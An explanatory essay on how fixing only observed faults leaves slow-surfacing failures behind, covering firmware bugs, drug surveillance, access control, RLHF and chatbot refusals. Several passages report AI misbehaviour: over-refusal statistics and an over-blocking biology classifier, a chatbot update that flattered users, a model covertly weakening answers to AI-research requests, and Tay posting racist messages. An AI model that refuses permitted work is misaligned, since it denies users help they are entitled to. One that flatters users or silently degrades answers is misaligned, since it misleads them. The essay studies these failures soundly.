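# Why fixing only observed failures may select for failures that are slow to surface

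## Repair on discovery and the claim about slow failures

Repair on discovery means improving a system by fixing only the faults whose failures someone has observed. Software companies, car makers, drug regulators and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all rely on it to some degree. They release or approve a product, watch for trouble and correct what they see. This works well for faults that surface quickly. Writers on software reliability and AI safety have argued that it works poorly for slow ones, and some argue that it can make slow ones more common.

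A hypothetical company stores family photographs. Every Monday its product team sorts the week's complaints about failed logins, slow uploads and rejected card payments, and by Friday it has fixed all of these problems. Meanwhile, a defect in the compression software is ruining one in every thousand of the original files. Customers don't notice because the app shows them small previews that the company stores separately. Most of them won't open the originals for about three years, when the company retires an old storage plan and asks them to download their archives. Until then nobody complains about the defect, and the number of ruined photographs grows even though the team fixes every problem it knows about.

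### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a system that can cause harm or malfunction, whether or not it has yet. A failure occurs each time a fault produces wrong or harmful behaviour. The compression defect is one fault, and each photograph it ruins is a failure.

Computer engineers make nearly the same distinction. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the field's standard vocabulary. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error, meaning a wrong state of the system, causes the failure, and a fault causes the error. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise. The paper also separates signalled failures, which set off a warning, from unsignalled ones, and it includes failures that people recognise only afterwards, through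 their consequences, because the specification never described the behaviour as wrong. So a fault may go unnoticed because it is dormant, or it may be active every day without setting off a warning.

Systems that decide what to let through can err in either direction. An over-restrictive failure blocks or withholds something the system should have allowed, as when a bank's fraud software declines an honest customer's payment or a chatbot refuses to give the ordinary dose of a common medicine. An under-restrictive failure allows or provides something the system should have blocked, as when the software approves a thief's payment or the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The customer learns of the declined payment within seconds, while the victim of the theft may not learn of it until a statement arrives weeks later. Not every pair of failures surfaces in this order, but where it does, a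 team that relies on complaints hears mostly about over-restrictive failures.

### The stages of detection delay

Detection delay is the time from when a fault enters use until someone recognises the failure and traces it to its cause. Something has to trigger the fault, harm has to follow, and people have to notice the harm and identify the cause. The news must also reach people who can act on it, before or after the cause is known, and they must then make the repair. Any of these stages can take up most of the time.

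Certain solid-state drives had defects that took years to trigger. In November 2019 a supplier told the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) that some of the drives it sold would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. Three months later HPE learned of a separate defect that would stop other drives at 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years. Cisco, which also sold drives with the 40,000-hour defect, attributes it to one faulty check, in which the software tested whether an index had passed a value N when the index could reach N+1. The mistake had no effect until the drive reached 40,000 hours, when it would report that it had no storage space left and go offline. Nobody could overlook a failure like that, so almost the whole delay came before the trigger.

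John Wentworth's AI safety essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) uses leaded petrol as an example of a product that passed its tests because the tests were short. The lead was active from the first tankful and made engines run more smoothly, but the damage it did to people built up over years. Revealing that damage would have taken a large trial lasting decades.

In other cases the harm is already visible, but nobody looks for it. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system built on language models. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and noticing them took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them. The system's more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70 per cent of them. In one incident the software stored an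 error message in place of research notes, and the language model turned the message into a confident report on a crisis at a technology company, which the user received as a routine digest. The figures show how far the time to notice a failure can exceed the time to repair it, but they are weak evidence of how common such failures are, because they come from one system with one operator and Wu selected the incidents for being silent.

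General Motors (GM) saw the ignition switch in its Chevrolet Cobalt fail early but took years to find the cause and recall the cars. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (Valukas, 2014) summarised for the US Senate the inquiry he had led for the company. The key could slip too easily to the "Accessory" position, which stalled the moving car. GM's engineers knew of the stalls from the start of production but did not class them as a safety problem, because those who investigated the car in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the same slip disabled the airbags. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch had it strengthened but kept the old part number. Investigators then spent years trying to work out why cars with apparently identical switches had such different accident records before and after the 2008 model year. An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer found the answer in 2013 by taking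 the switches apart and comparing them. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

Others had made the connection much earlier. A police report on a fatal 2006 crash in Wisconsin raised the link between ignition and airbags, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*, and the US road safety regulator later conceded that it had discounted such findings or not fully investigated them. The correct explanation had been written down about seven years before GM accepted it. Better handling of outside reports could have saved much of that time, but it would not have helped the owners of the drives, who had no symptom to report.

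### Rare faults and delayed harm

A fault can be hard to find because it is rare or because its harm is delayed. A rare fault seldom causes a failure, but the failure is visible at once. Delayed harm appears only long after the act that caused it. Adding users affects the two very differently, and we can see this with simple arithmetic.

Suppose *n* people use a product, a fault affects each of them with probability *p* in any month, and anyone affected notices immediately and traces the cause. The fault then surfaces about *np* times a month. This is its discovery rate, λ, the chance per short unit of time or use that someone finds it. The expected wait for the first discovery is 1/λ, or 1/(*np*) months. If *p* is one in 10,000, the average wait is ten months with 1,000 users and about three days with 100,000.

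Now let the harm take *L* months to appear. The expected wait becomes

*L* + 1/(*np*).

If *L*, the time between the first harmful act and its first visible effect, is 36 months, the fault takes 46 months to surface in the smaller product and slightly more than 36 in the larger one. Adding users cannot bring this below 36 months. It also increases the harm done before discovery, because the fault causes about *npL* further cases during those *L* months, which is fewer than four for the smaller product and 360 for the larger.

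Real delays vary from person to person, which weakens the result. A large population will include some people who are harmed early, and it makes it easier to detect an unusually high number of cases. Many short trials can substitute for a long one when a fault is rare, but a month-long test will miss a harm that always takes at least a year to appear, however many people take part.

Pharmacology has a separate category for delayed drug reactions. *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults* (2026) describes a classification that began in 1977 with two types of reaction, those that follow predictably from the dose and those that do not. Later authors extended it to six types. A violent allergic reaction to penicillin belongs to the unpredictable type, while tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movement that certain drugs can cause, belongs to the delayed type, one of the later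 additions.

The rules for drug trials make the same separation. Japan's medicines regulator, PMDA, shares a guideline with other countries' agencies through ICH, the international council that harmonises such rules. Under this guideline, a company developing a medicine for long-term use should expect to treat about 1,500 people. It should also follow at least 100 of them for a full year, because some serious reactions may begin only after six months of treatment. The second requirement is a much weaker safeguard. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, regulators can be reasonably confident only that the true rate over a year is no higher than 3 per cent, so a delayed harm rarer than that can easily go undetected.

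### Three claims about what repair leaves behind

The suspicion that repair on discovery favours slow failures contains three claims of increasing strength.

The weakest version of the claim is that slow failures are left in place. This is nearly true by definition, since a team that repairs on discovery cannot fix a fault it has not discovered. Evidence is needed on how many such faults there are, how long they last and how much damage they do before they are discovered.

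A stronger claim is that slow failures come to dominate what remains. Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which 90 surface quickly and 10 slowly. After a year of repairs, 3 quick faults and 9 slow ones are left. The slow share has risen from 10 per cent to 75 per cent, even though the team added no slow faults and removed one. This is called passive selection, and it happens because most of the quick faults have been repaired. The system can still get safer every month, but the faults people have already found become a poor guide to the ones they have not.

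The strongest claim is that the process produces more slow failures. For this to be true of the imaginary system, the number of slow faults would have to end above 10, or at least above what it would have been if the team had left the system alone. This is active selection, in which the repair or training process creates or strengthens failures that escape notice. Single instances are easy to find. One fix that Wu records, a routine for retrying failed operations, silently killed twenty other scripts partway through their work. But any repair could cause an accident like that. Active selection requires a steady pressure, meaning some feature of the process that rewards a change for hiding a failure as much as for removing it. A rising share of slow faults is not evidence of such pressure, because passive selection alone would produce it.

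### Post-market surveillance and RLHF

Medicine and AI each have an organised form of repair on discovery. In medicine it is post-market surveillance, which means watching for harm from a product after it has been approved and put on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs such a system for medicines. Its *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs* explains that trials on several hundred to several thousand patients cannot reveal every side effect. Doctors and patients may report suspected reactions through the MedWatch scheme, and manufacturers must report the ones they learn of. FDA staff search a database of these reports for patterns. They can respond with a change to the drug's label or a warning letter to doctors, and on rare occasions they reconsider the approval.

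Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human judgments of the model's answers and use those judgments to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Third, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check.

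A low rating works as a discovery and the adjustment that follows as a repair, but the repair changes the model's general tendencies rather than one identified fault. The two systems also differ greatly in their feedback window, the period after an action when its effects can still influence a rating, test or repair decision. A doctor can report a reaction years after the first prescription. In RLHF, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out, people usually judge an answer during the interaction, before they have acted on it. They have to guess how it will turn out, and *RLHS* (2025), a paper on giving raters simulated hindsight, calls the value they expect the "foresight value".

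Developers can still catch a fault quickly if it is visible in the text, as flattery is. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to the company's chatbot, completed on a Friday in April 2025, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If the update had instead made the chatbot give advice that pleased users at first but turned out badly a year later, OpenAI would have had no such signal that weekend.

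### Origins of the idea

The passive form of the argument comes from software reliability theory in the 1990s. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) published a mathematical model in which testing removes the fewest bugs consistent with the tests, leaving as many as possible latent. They had presented the work at a seminar in Cambridge in May 1996, and they acknowledge that Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield published a similar result that December, under less general assumptions.

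In 2022, the active form of the claim entered the debate on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Wentworth argued that developers who train away the problems they can see may also be making problems harder to notice, and called RLHF the method most likely to do this.

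## Which mistakes are noticed first: wrongly refusing or wrongly allowing

A spam filter can wrongly let an advertisement through or wrongly hide a job offer. The recipient sees the advertisement and can report it with one click, but never sees the job offer, and the employer may assume that the candidate has lost interest. With an office badge reader, wrong refusals tend to be noticed first. An employee whose badge doesn't work calls the security desk within minutes, but a badge that opens a door it shouldn't causes no trouble until someone uses it to steal a laptop.

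### What brings a mistake to light

How soon a mistake is noticed depends first on whom it harms. The locked-out employee loses working time and has every reason to complain. An employee whose badge opens too many doors loses nothing, and the harm falls later on the owner of the laptop, who wasn't there when the door opened. It also matters whether people know what they have lost. The locked-out employee and the laptop's owner know, but the job candidate does not. Someone who knows of a loss must still trace it to its cause, and the laptop's owner may suspect a visitor or a cleaner long before anyone checks the badge records. The person then needs someone to tell. The locked-out employee can call the security desk, but the employer whose message vanished has no dealings with the company that runs the candidate's mailbox.

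A mistake usually reaches the people who can fix it only if those harmed notice the loss, trace it to the mistake and report it, so one weak step can keep most cases hidden. Suppose that 90 per cent of the people harmed notice the loss, 10 per cent of those trace it correctly and half of those report it. The team then hears of only 4.5 per cent of the cases.

### Denied requests and excess permissions

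Access control rules decide who may open which files, web pages and databases on a computer system. System administrators write these rules and change them as staff join, leave and move between jobs. People usually notice wrongly denied access before wrongly granted access. *Multiview*, a paper by Shen, Shan and Zhou on diagnosing wrongly denied requests, observes that users contact administrators when the system denies a request but rarely notice or mention permissions they shouldn't have. A system that grants too much access keeps working normally, and according to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023), "no one will complain about it". The survey gives the example of the US bank Capital One, which discovered a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the misconfiguration that caused it.

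In *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025) write that excess permissions often stay hidden until someone reviews the permissions, a red team (people a company asks to attack its own systems) finds them, or a real attacker uses them. They base this on their experience managing access control at several companies. They also built a tool that lists every request whose answer changes when an administrator changes the rules, and ran it on 193 public configurations of popular web applications. It exposed 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 configurations. By the time the paper appeared, maintainers had confirmed 54 of the vulnerabilities and fixed 44.

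In one case, an administrator had added copies of a database to a website and written a rule to block public access to files whose names ended in "sql". One copy was compressed and its name ended in "sql.gz", so anyone could download it, along with the account details of users and administrators. Another vulnerability was in a package downloaded more than ten million times. Heavy use does little to expose a fault like this, because visitors who never request the unprotected directory won't notice it, and attackers who find it won't want to report it. Similarly, in tests, the tool found at most 80 per cent of the changes in access when the researchers replayed requests from past logs, but found all of them when it generated every combination of user, file and action.

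Wrong denials are noticed quickly, and fixing them is one way that excess permissions arise. In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), Xu and colleagues found that many administrators worked by trial and error, partly because the software's messages gave too little information about why it had denied the request. *From Paranoia to Compliance*, by Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, reports that the study covered 486 cases, some from question-and-answer websites. Shen and colleagues report that the fix introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1 per cent of cases. The share among all denials may be lower, because people tend to take only their harder problems to a public forum. The advice there can also be poor. In one discussion of the Apache web server, the most popular answer was to switch off its access control altogether.

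Shen and colleagues tested whether better information would help. Their program, also called Multiview, tries out changes to the rules and lists several ways to allow the denied request, each granting as little extra access as possible. It also shows how each change would affect the rest of the system. Eleven professionals and nine graduate students worked through five realistic complaints, some with Multiview's report and some without, and a security expert judged their fixes. Without the report, 22 of 50 attempts (44 per cent) left the system insecure, compared with 1 of 50 (2 per cent) with it. Participants also finished 62 per cent faster on average with the report.

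In one task, a student volunteer could not open the current year's graduate applications. Four of the ten participants without the report added the volunteer to the group of admission officers, who could also read sensitive files such as financial records. In another task, three participants searched for the error message online and copied a command that opened a series of directories to every user of the machine. The volunteer and the user in the second task would have had no further complaint.

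Administrators usually test a repair by checking whether the complaint stops, and a fix that grants too much passes this test as easily as one that grants the right amount. The broad fix is often quicker to write, too. Administrators who repair a batch of wrong denials this way will tend to leave some excess permissions behind, which comes close to the steady pressure that active selection requires. More informative denial messages seem to relieve much of this pressure. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) gave system administrators six denied requests to resolve and found that such messages cut the number of insecure fixes from 27 to 1. Both experiments were small, with 20 and 32 participants, and both tested the researchers' own tools, but the effects are large.

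### False alarms and missed errors in bug-finding software

Administrators react to complaints one at a time. Coverity, a company that sold a program that searches source code for defects without running it, built a similar preference for avoiding noticeable mistakes into its product. Such a program can be over-restrictive and raise a false alarm about sound code, or under-restrictive and miss a real defect. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, written in December 2009, the program's makers asked whether missed errors matter when customers don't fix all the errors they are shown. "Of course not; they are invisible," they answered, but they gave some exceptions. Some potential customers tested the program on defects they had planted in their code, and many tested it on serious bugs from their own past. These customers could notice a missed error because they already knew where it was.

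False alarms had immediate consequences. When they made up more than about 30 per cent of the reports, users began to ignore the program, and real defects got lost among the false ones. Users who had lost trust then dismissed complicated reports as false too, which lowered their trust further. If the first three or so reports were wrong, people tended to dismiss the program altogether. Coverity aimed to keep false alarms below 20 per cent for its established checks, and it typically chose to reduce false alarms over finding more bugs when it couldn't do both.

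That preference shaped the product. The company abandoned some kinds of analysis because users might not understand the reports. For many years it left out checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. It could find these errors without much difficulty but could not explain them to many of its users. Meanwhile, the code that suppressed false alarms became far more sophisticated than in the original research version, and because this code only removed messages, nobody had to explain it to customers.

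Even the tool's makers were slow to notice the errors it missed. For more than nine months, a bug made their early research version ignore most uses of arrays, a basic way of storing lists of data. They later relied on detailed testing to prevent such blatant failures, but still struggled to uncover the effects of subtler bugs because they rarely had access to their customers' code.

Coverity may still have chosen well. People who ignore a program don't fix the bugs it reports, so cutting false alarms may have led customers to repair more defects in total. But customers labelled each report as true or false, which gave the company steady evidence about false alarms, and those labels could not cover defects the program had never reported.

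### Refusals and harmful answers from chat assistants

When a chatbot wrongly refuses a request, the user sees the refusal at once, usually knows the request was harmless, and can complain in public or click a feedback button. A user it wrongly helps may be happy with the answer. If the answer contains bad medical advice, the harm may come months later and look like bad luck. If it helps a criminal write convincing fraudulent emails, the victims are strangers who don't know a chatbot was involved, and the criminal has every reason to keep quiet.

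Researchers measure wrong refusals, or over-refusal, by giving models harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful requests. Recent results vary widely with the model and the subject. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to adopt personas from different social groups. Wrong refusals fell sharply between earlier and later Llama models and also fell in the Qwen models. They rose in the newer Gemma2 models, one of which wrongly refused 13.18 per cent of prompts in a task on judging offensiveness. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that looks after patients. Wrong refusals were rare overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 per cent of the harmless instructions and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3 per cent.

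Some of the highest refusal rates come from prompts about biological research. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested such prompts, rates ranged from zero for DeepSeek R1 to 97.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 refused even benign prompts 91.7 per cent of the time, although the test had only 12 of them, each run five times.

A refusal may come from a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests for danger, rather than from the model itself. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it examined scored almost perfectly on older tests of over-refusal, but wrong refusals remained common for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a harder set of harmless prompts. The classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of these prompts and the model refused a further 6.2 per cent itself, so the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of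 the wrong refusals.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, loosened such a classifier in the summer of 2026. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, the company described the model's safeguards as deliberately conservative and expected them to catch fewer harmless requests over time (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). At first the safeguards diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, and the over-blocking became a running joke (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent in testing, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

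Users complained about wrong refusals and Anthropic then loosened the limit, as we would expect from the four conditions. But the complaints may not have been the main cause, since Anthropic had planned to loosen the limit from the start. It also kept the block on work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. And it had looked for wrong permissions without waiting for someone to be harmed. Constantin reports that the company's own tests had found that the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". Still, anyone with a biology question could discover a wrong refusal, while few people outside the company could discover a wrong permission. The 85 per cent fall in diversions measures how much less the classifier blocks, but not how many dangerous requests now get through.

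Wrong refusals surface quickly only if users can see them, and Fable 5 also had a limit that they could not see. The model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI systems, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that critics learned of the limit from a paragraph in the 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety, and protested within hours of the release. The company apologised and promised to make the limit visible. In a statement quoted by Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said that users would see when the system passed a flagged request to an older model.

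A user who received a mistakenly weakened answer could easily have assumed it was the model's best. Anthropic disclosed the limit so early that nobody can tell how long users would have taken to notice it on their own. Without that disclosure, this over-restrictive failure might have stayed hidden as long as an overly permissive one does.

People who see a refusal may leave without complaining. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. A developer may see only a fall in use, which could equally come from a high price or a better competitor.

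Harmful answers can surface quickly when many people see them. In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users provoked it into posting racist messages, and the company withdrew it within a day. The fault was visible in the text itself, as was the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update.

### When wrong refusals stay hidden

For a medicines regulator, a wrong refusal is usually harder to see than a wrong approval. If the regulator approves a drug that injures people, the patients know what they took, as do their doctors, and agencies such as the FDA collect reports, although the harm can take years to find. If it rejects a drug that would have saved lives, patients keep dying of their disease as before. Suppose 10,000 people a year die of a heart condition and a rejected drug would have saved 1,000 of them. Recorded deaths stay at 10,000, nobody can tell which 1,000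 people would have lived, and their families have no reason to connect the deaths with the regulator's decision.

The public can therefore blame a regulator more easily for a drug it approved than for one it withheld, which gives the regulator a reason to be too cautious. Some economists have long criticised the FDA for this. Patients can sometimes make the harm caused by delay visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew that they or their friends had a fatal disease and which drugs were in trials, and they had an organisation that could speak for them. People who have never heard of a possible treatment for their disease are in a much weaker position.

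Similarly, a bank learns which of its borrowers default, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the records contain outcomes, or "labels", only for people whom an earlier decision approved. Suppose a bank accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of those borrowers default. Its records show a default rate of 5 per cent, but anywhere from none to all of the 200 rejected applicants might have repaid.

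Rejected loan applicants know that the bank has turned them down and can complain, but they have no quick way to prove the refusal wrong. When an employee cannot open a file, a manager can confirm in a minute that the employee needs it. Showing that an applicant would have repaid a loan requires someone to make the loan. Unless another bank does so and the first bank learns the result, the first bank has only the applicant's word that the refusal was a mistake.

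Rejection can also make later decisions worse. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model a person or organisation that must accept or reject a series of related opportunities after a rough look at each. In their model, each acceptance adds to the information for judging the next opportunity, while a rejection returns that information to its starting level, so the next judgment rests on less knowledge.

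*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) introduced the general form of this problem, the "hot stove effect". The name refers to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one either. Denrell explains the mechanism in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Learners who pursue the options they think well of correct their overestimates, because they keep trying those options and find out when one is worse than they believed. They don't correct their underestimates, because they avoid the options they think badly of.

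For example, suppose a bank has 100 branches, each of which makes one loan to a self-employed customer, and 90 per cent of such customers repay. In about 10 branches the first borrower defaults, and the manager stops lending to the self-employed. The other 90 branches make nine more loans each. If every branch then estimates the repayment rate from its own records, 10 branches will put it at zero and the rest at about 91 per cent on average. The average estimate across the bank is about 82 per cent, below the true rate of 90 per cent, and the 10 branches that stopped lending will collect no evidence that could correct their estimates.

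Denrell shows that the bias persists even when learners try a disliked option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Most learners who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, will still underestimate the option's value.

Whether wrong refusals or wrong approvals are noticed first depends on the setting. A lender that relies on loan outcomes will miss the good applicants it rejected, because it sees outcomes only for the loans it approved. Complaints, however, come mostly from people who were refused. In access control, these complaints arrive before the harm from excess permissions and are easy to verify. The order can also change within one setting when a refusal becomes invisible or a harmful answer becomes public.

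### How unequal reporting moves a limit

If people report one kind of mistake more often than the other, a team that responds fairly to every report can still end up with a badly placed limit. Suppose the team can make the limit looser or stricter in very small steps. It loosens the limit by one step for each reported wrong refusal and tightens it by one step for each reported wrong permission. Let *R* be the number of wrong refusals a month and *P* the number of wrong permissions, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of each that people report. The limit then loosens by an average of *aR* − *bP* steps a month. It stops drifting when *aR* = *bP*, or

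*P*/*R* = *a*/*b*.

Suppose people report 50 per cent of wrong refusals and 2 per cent of wrong permissions, though real rates would vary between systems. The limit then settles where wrong permissions are 25 times as common as wrong refusals (0.50/0.02). It will return there after a disturbance, because a stricter limit produces more complaints about refusals and a looser one more reports of harm.

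Suppose there are 50 wrong refusals and 50 wrong permissions a month, and that halving the wrong refusals always doubles the wrong permissions. The team hears of 25 wrong refusals and one wrong permission, so it keeps loosening the limit until there are 10 wrong refusals and 250 wrong permissions a month. At the same reporting rates, each kind now produces five reports, so the limit looks well balanced. Reports have fallen from 26 a month to 10, but the actual number of mistakes has risen from 100 to 260.

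A team might give more weight to the more serious mistake. If it tightens the limit by *w* steps for each reported wrong permission, the balance moves to *P*/*R* = *a*/(*wb*), which is 25/*w* at these reporting rates. Suppose a wrong permission does 100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, and the team sets *w* to 100 to match. The limit then settles where there are 100 wrong refusals and 25 wrong permissions a month. This is much safer than before, but a stricter limit would do less harm. If a wrong refusal counts as one unit of harm, the total is *R* + 100*P*. Under the assumed trade-off, this is lowest when *R* = 100*P*, at 500 wrong refusals and 5 wrong permissions a month. To reach that point, the team must also correct for the missing reports by setting *w* to 100 × 25, or 2,500.

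| Reporting and response | Wrong refusals a month | Wrong permissions a month | Units of harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| People report every mistake; equal steps | 50 | 50 | 5,050 |
| People report 50% and 2%; equal steps | 10 | 250 | 25,010 |
| Same reporting; 100 steps per wrong permission | 100 | 25 | 2,600 |
| Same reporting; 2,500 steps per wrong permission | 500 | 5 | 1,000 |

The safest rule in the table would be hard to follow. With five wrong permissions a month and a 2 per cent reporting rate, the team would receive a report of one every ten months on average, and would then have to tighten the limit by 2,500 steps. Between reports, it would have to resist about 250 complaints a month about refusals, or loosen the limit a little for each one and trust that the next report would lead it to tighten the limit again.

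Delay makes the drift worse at first. If every wrong permission takes a year to surface, the team hears only about wrong refusals in the first year and may loosen the limit well past the point of balance. Reports of wrong permissions from that period then arrive over the following year and lead the team to tighten the limit again. Lenders would tend to drift toward tighter limits instead. If the two reporting rates were swapped, the limit would tighten until wrong refusals were 25 times as common as wrong permissions.

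The calculation assumes that the team can reduce one mistake only by accepting more of the other, but real repairs can reduce one without increasing the other. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found almost no correlation across 72 models between the rate of over-refusal and the rate of compliance with harmful instructions (−0.099 on a scale from −1 to 1), so a model can refuse fewer harmless requests without obeying a larger number of dangerous ones. Administrators who used Multiview's report likewise restored access in nearly every case without opening a security hole. The drift occurs when a team moves a threshold without improving the judgment behind it, which is often the easiest way to respond to many complaints.

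## How repair on discovery changes the mix of remaining faults

A team can set a limit in the wrong place when people report one kind of mistake more often than another. The mix of faults left in a product also changes when people find some faults sooner than others. Even if the team repairs every fault as soon as someone finds it, the faults that surface quickly are repaired first, so slower ones make up a growing share of those that remain. Simple arithmetic shows how fast the mix changes and how much trouble the remaining faults can cause.

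### The survival of a single fault

Suppose a fault has a constant discovery rate λ, and the team repairs it as soon as someone finds it. The chance of discovery in a short interval *h* is about λ*h*, so the fault survives the interval with probability 1 − λ*h*. To last until time *t* it has to survive *t*/*h* such intervals in a row, which has a probability of (1 − λ*h*)^(*t*/*h*). As the intervals shrink, this approaches

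e^(−λ*t*),

where e is about 2.718. A fault with this discovery rate lasts for a time 1/λ on average. If that average is one week, the fault has a 37 per cent chance of lasting longer than a week and a 2 per cent chance of lasting longer than four weeks.

Now suppose a company releases a product with 100 quick faults, which people find after one week on average, and 10 slow faults, which they find after three years on average. The formula gives the expected numbers:

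| Weeks since release | Quick faults left | Slow faults left | Slow share | Discoveries a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 9% | 100 |
| 1 | 36.8 | 9.9 | 21% | 36.9 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 9.9 | 42% | 13.6 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 84% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 9.5 | over 99% | 0.09 |
| 26 | almost none | 8.5 | nearly 100% | 0.05 |

After 26 weeks almost none of the quick faults remain, but about 8.5 of the slow ones do. Through this passive selection, slow faults have gone from 9 per cent of all faults to nearly all of them, even though their number has fallen slightly. The product is much better, with fewer than 9 faults instead of 110.

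By week 8, discoveries (last column) have dropped by 99.9 per cent, from 100 a week to about one every eleven weeks, but the number of remaining faults has dropped by only 91 per cent. A manager who relied on the rate of new reports would far underestimate how many faults were left.

Demographers know the same effect from death rates. When members of a group face different risks, those at highest risk tend to leave first, so the average risk can fall even if nobody's own risk changes. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, apply this to released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free, which doesn't prove that individual prisoners reform. Suppose 80 per cent of a group face a constant risk of 0.06 per unit of time and the other 20 per cent a constant risk of 0.01. The average risk starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units, because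 most of the high-risk members have gone by then. The paper also notes that geologists have had to drill further and further to find a given amount of oil. They could still have been getting more skilful, since they tend to find the biggest and easiest fields first.

A software team may need longer and longer to find each new fault even if the remaining faults have not become better hidden, so longer searches are not evidence of active selection.

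### Products that keep changing

Most products never stop changing, and developers add new faults while users are finding old ones. Little's law, a theorem about queues, gives the average number of faults present:

number present = arrival rate × average stay.

To prove Little's law, suppose that *N* faults enter a product over *T* months and that their stays add up to *A* months. The arrival rate is *N*/*T* and the average stay is *A*/*N*. Multiplying them gives *A*/*T*, which is the average number of faults present. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains that the law holds because each item waiting in a queue adds to the queue's length and to its own waiting time at the same moment. The law doesn't depend on the order in which items leave, and it applies to each class of item separately.

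Suppose developers add ten quick faults a month, each lasting a week, and one slow fault a month, lasting 36 months on average. A week is about 0.23 of a month, so the product contains about 2.3 quick faults at any time (10 × 0.23) and 36 slow ones (1 × 36). Slow faults make up 9 per cent of the faults added but 94 per cent of those in the product.

Once the numbers have settled, the team also finds about ten quick faults and one slow one each month. Its repair log therefore consists almost entirely of quick faults, even though most of the faults still in the product are slow. If the team used the log to choose what to improve, it might work on fixing quick faults twice as fast. That would lower the average number of faults in the product by about one, while finding slow faults twice as fast would lower it by 18.

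The slow faults take years to build up. If the product starts with none and each fault has a constant discovery rate, there will be about 10 after one year, 23 after three years and 31 after six. Their number can rise steeply without any active selection because developers add them at a constant rate. Without repairs, there would be 72 after six years.

### Why large systems improve slowly

Real faults vary in how often they cause failures, which explains why large programs become reliable slowly. A single bug that affects a fixed share of random tests has an exponentially shrinking chance of surviving, so a program with one bug should become reliable quickly. In large programs, the chance that the next test fails after *t* tests is close to *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant, and this falls much more slowly. According to Brady and colleagues, Adams first measured this pattern in the bug history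 of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

Their explanation is that many exponential curves with very different rates add up to *k*/*t*. Suppose a program has 60 faults in six groups of ten. A fault in the first group takes an average of one hour of testing to cause a failure, and faults in the other groups take an average of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours respectively. After 100 hours of testing, the faults in the first two groups have almost certainly been fixed. Nearly all the faults in the last three groups remain, but they seldom cause a failure. The third group accounts for 78 per cent of the remaining failure rate, and the program fails about once every 21 hours.

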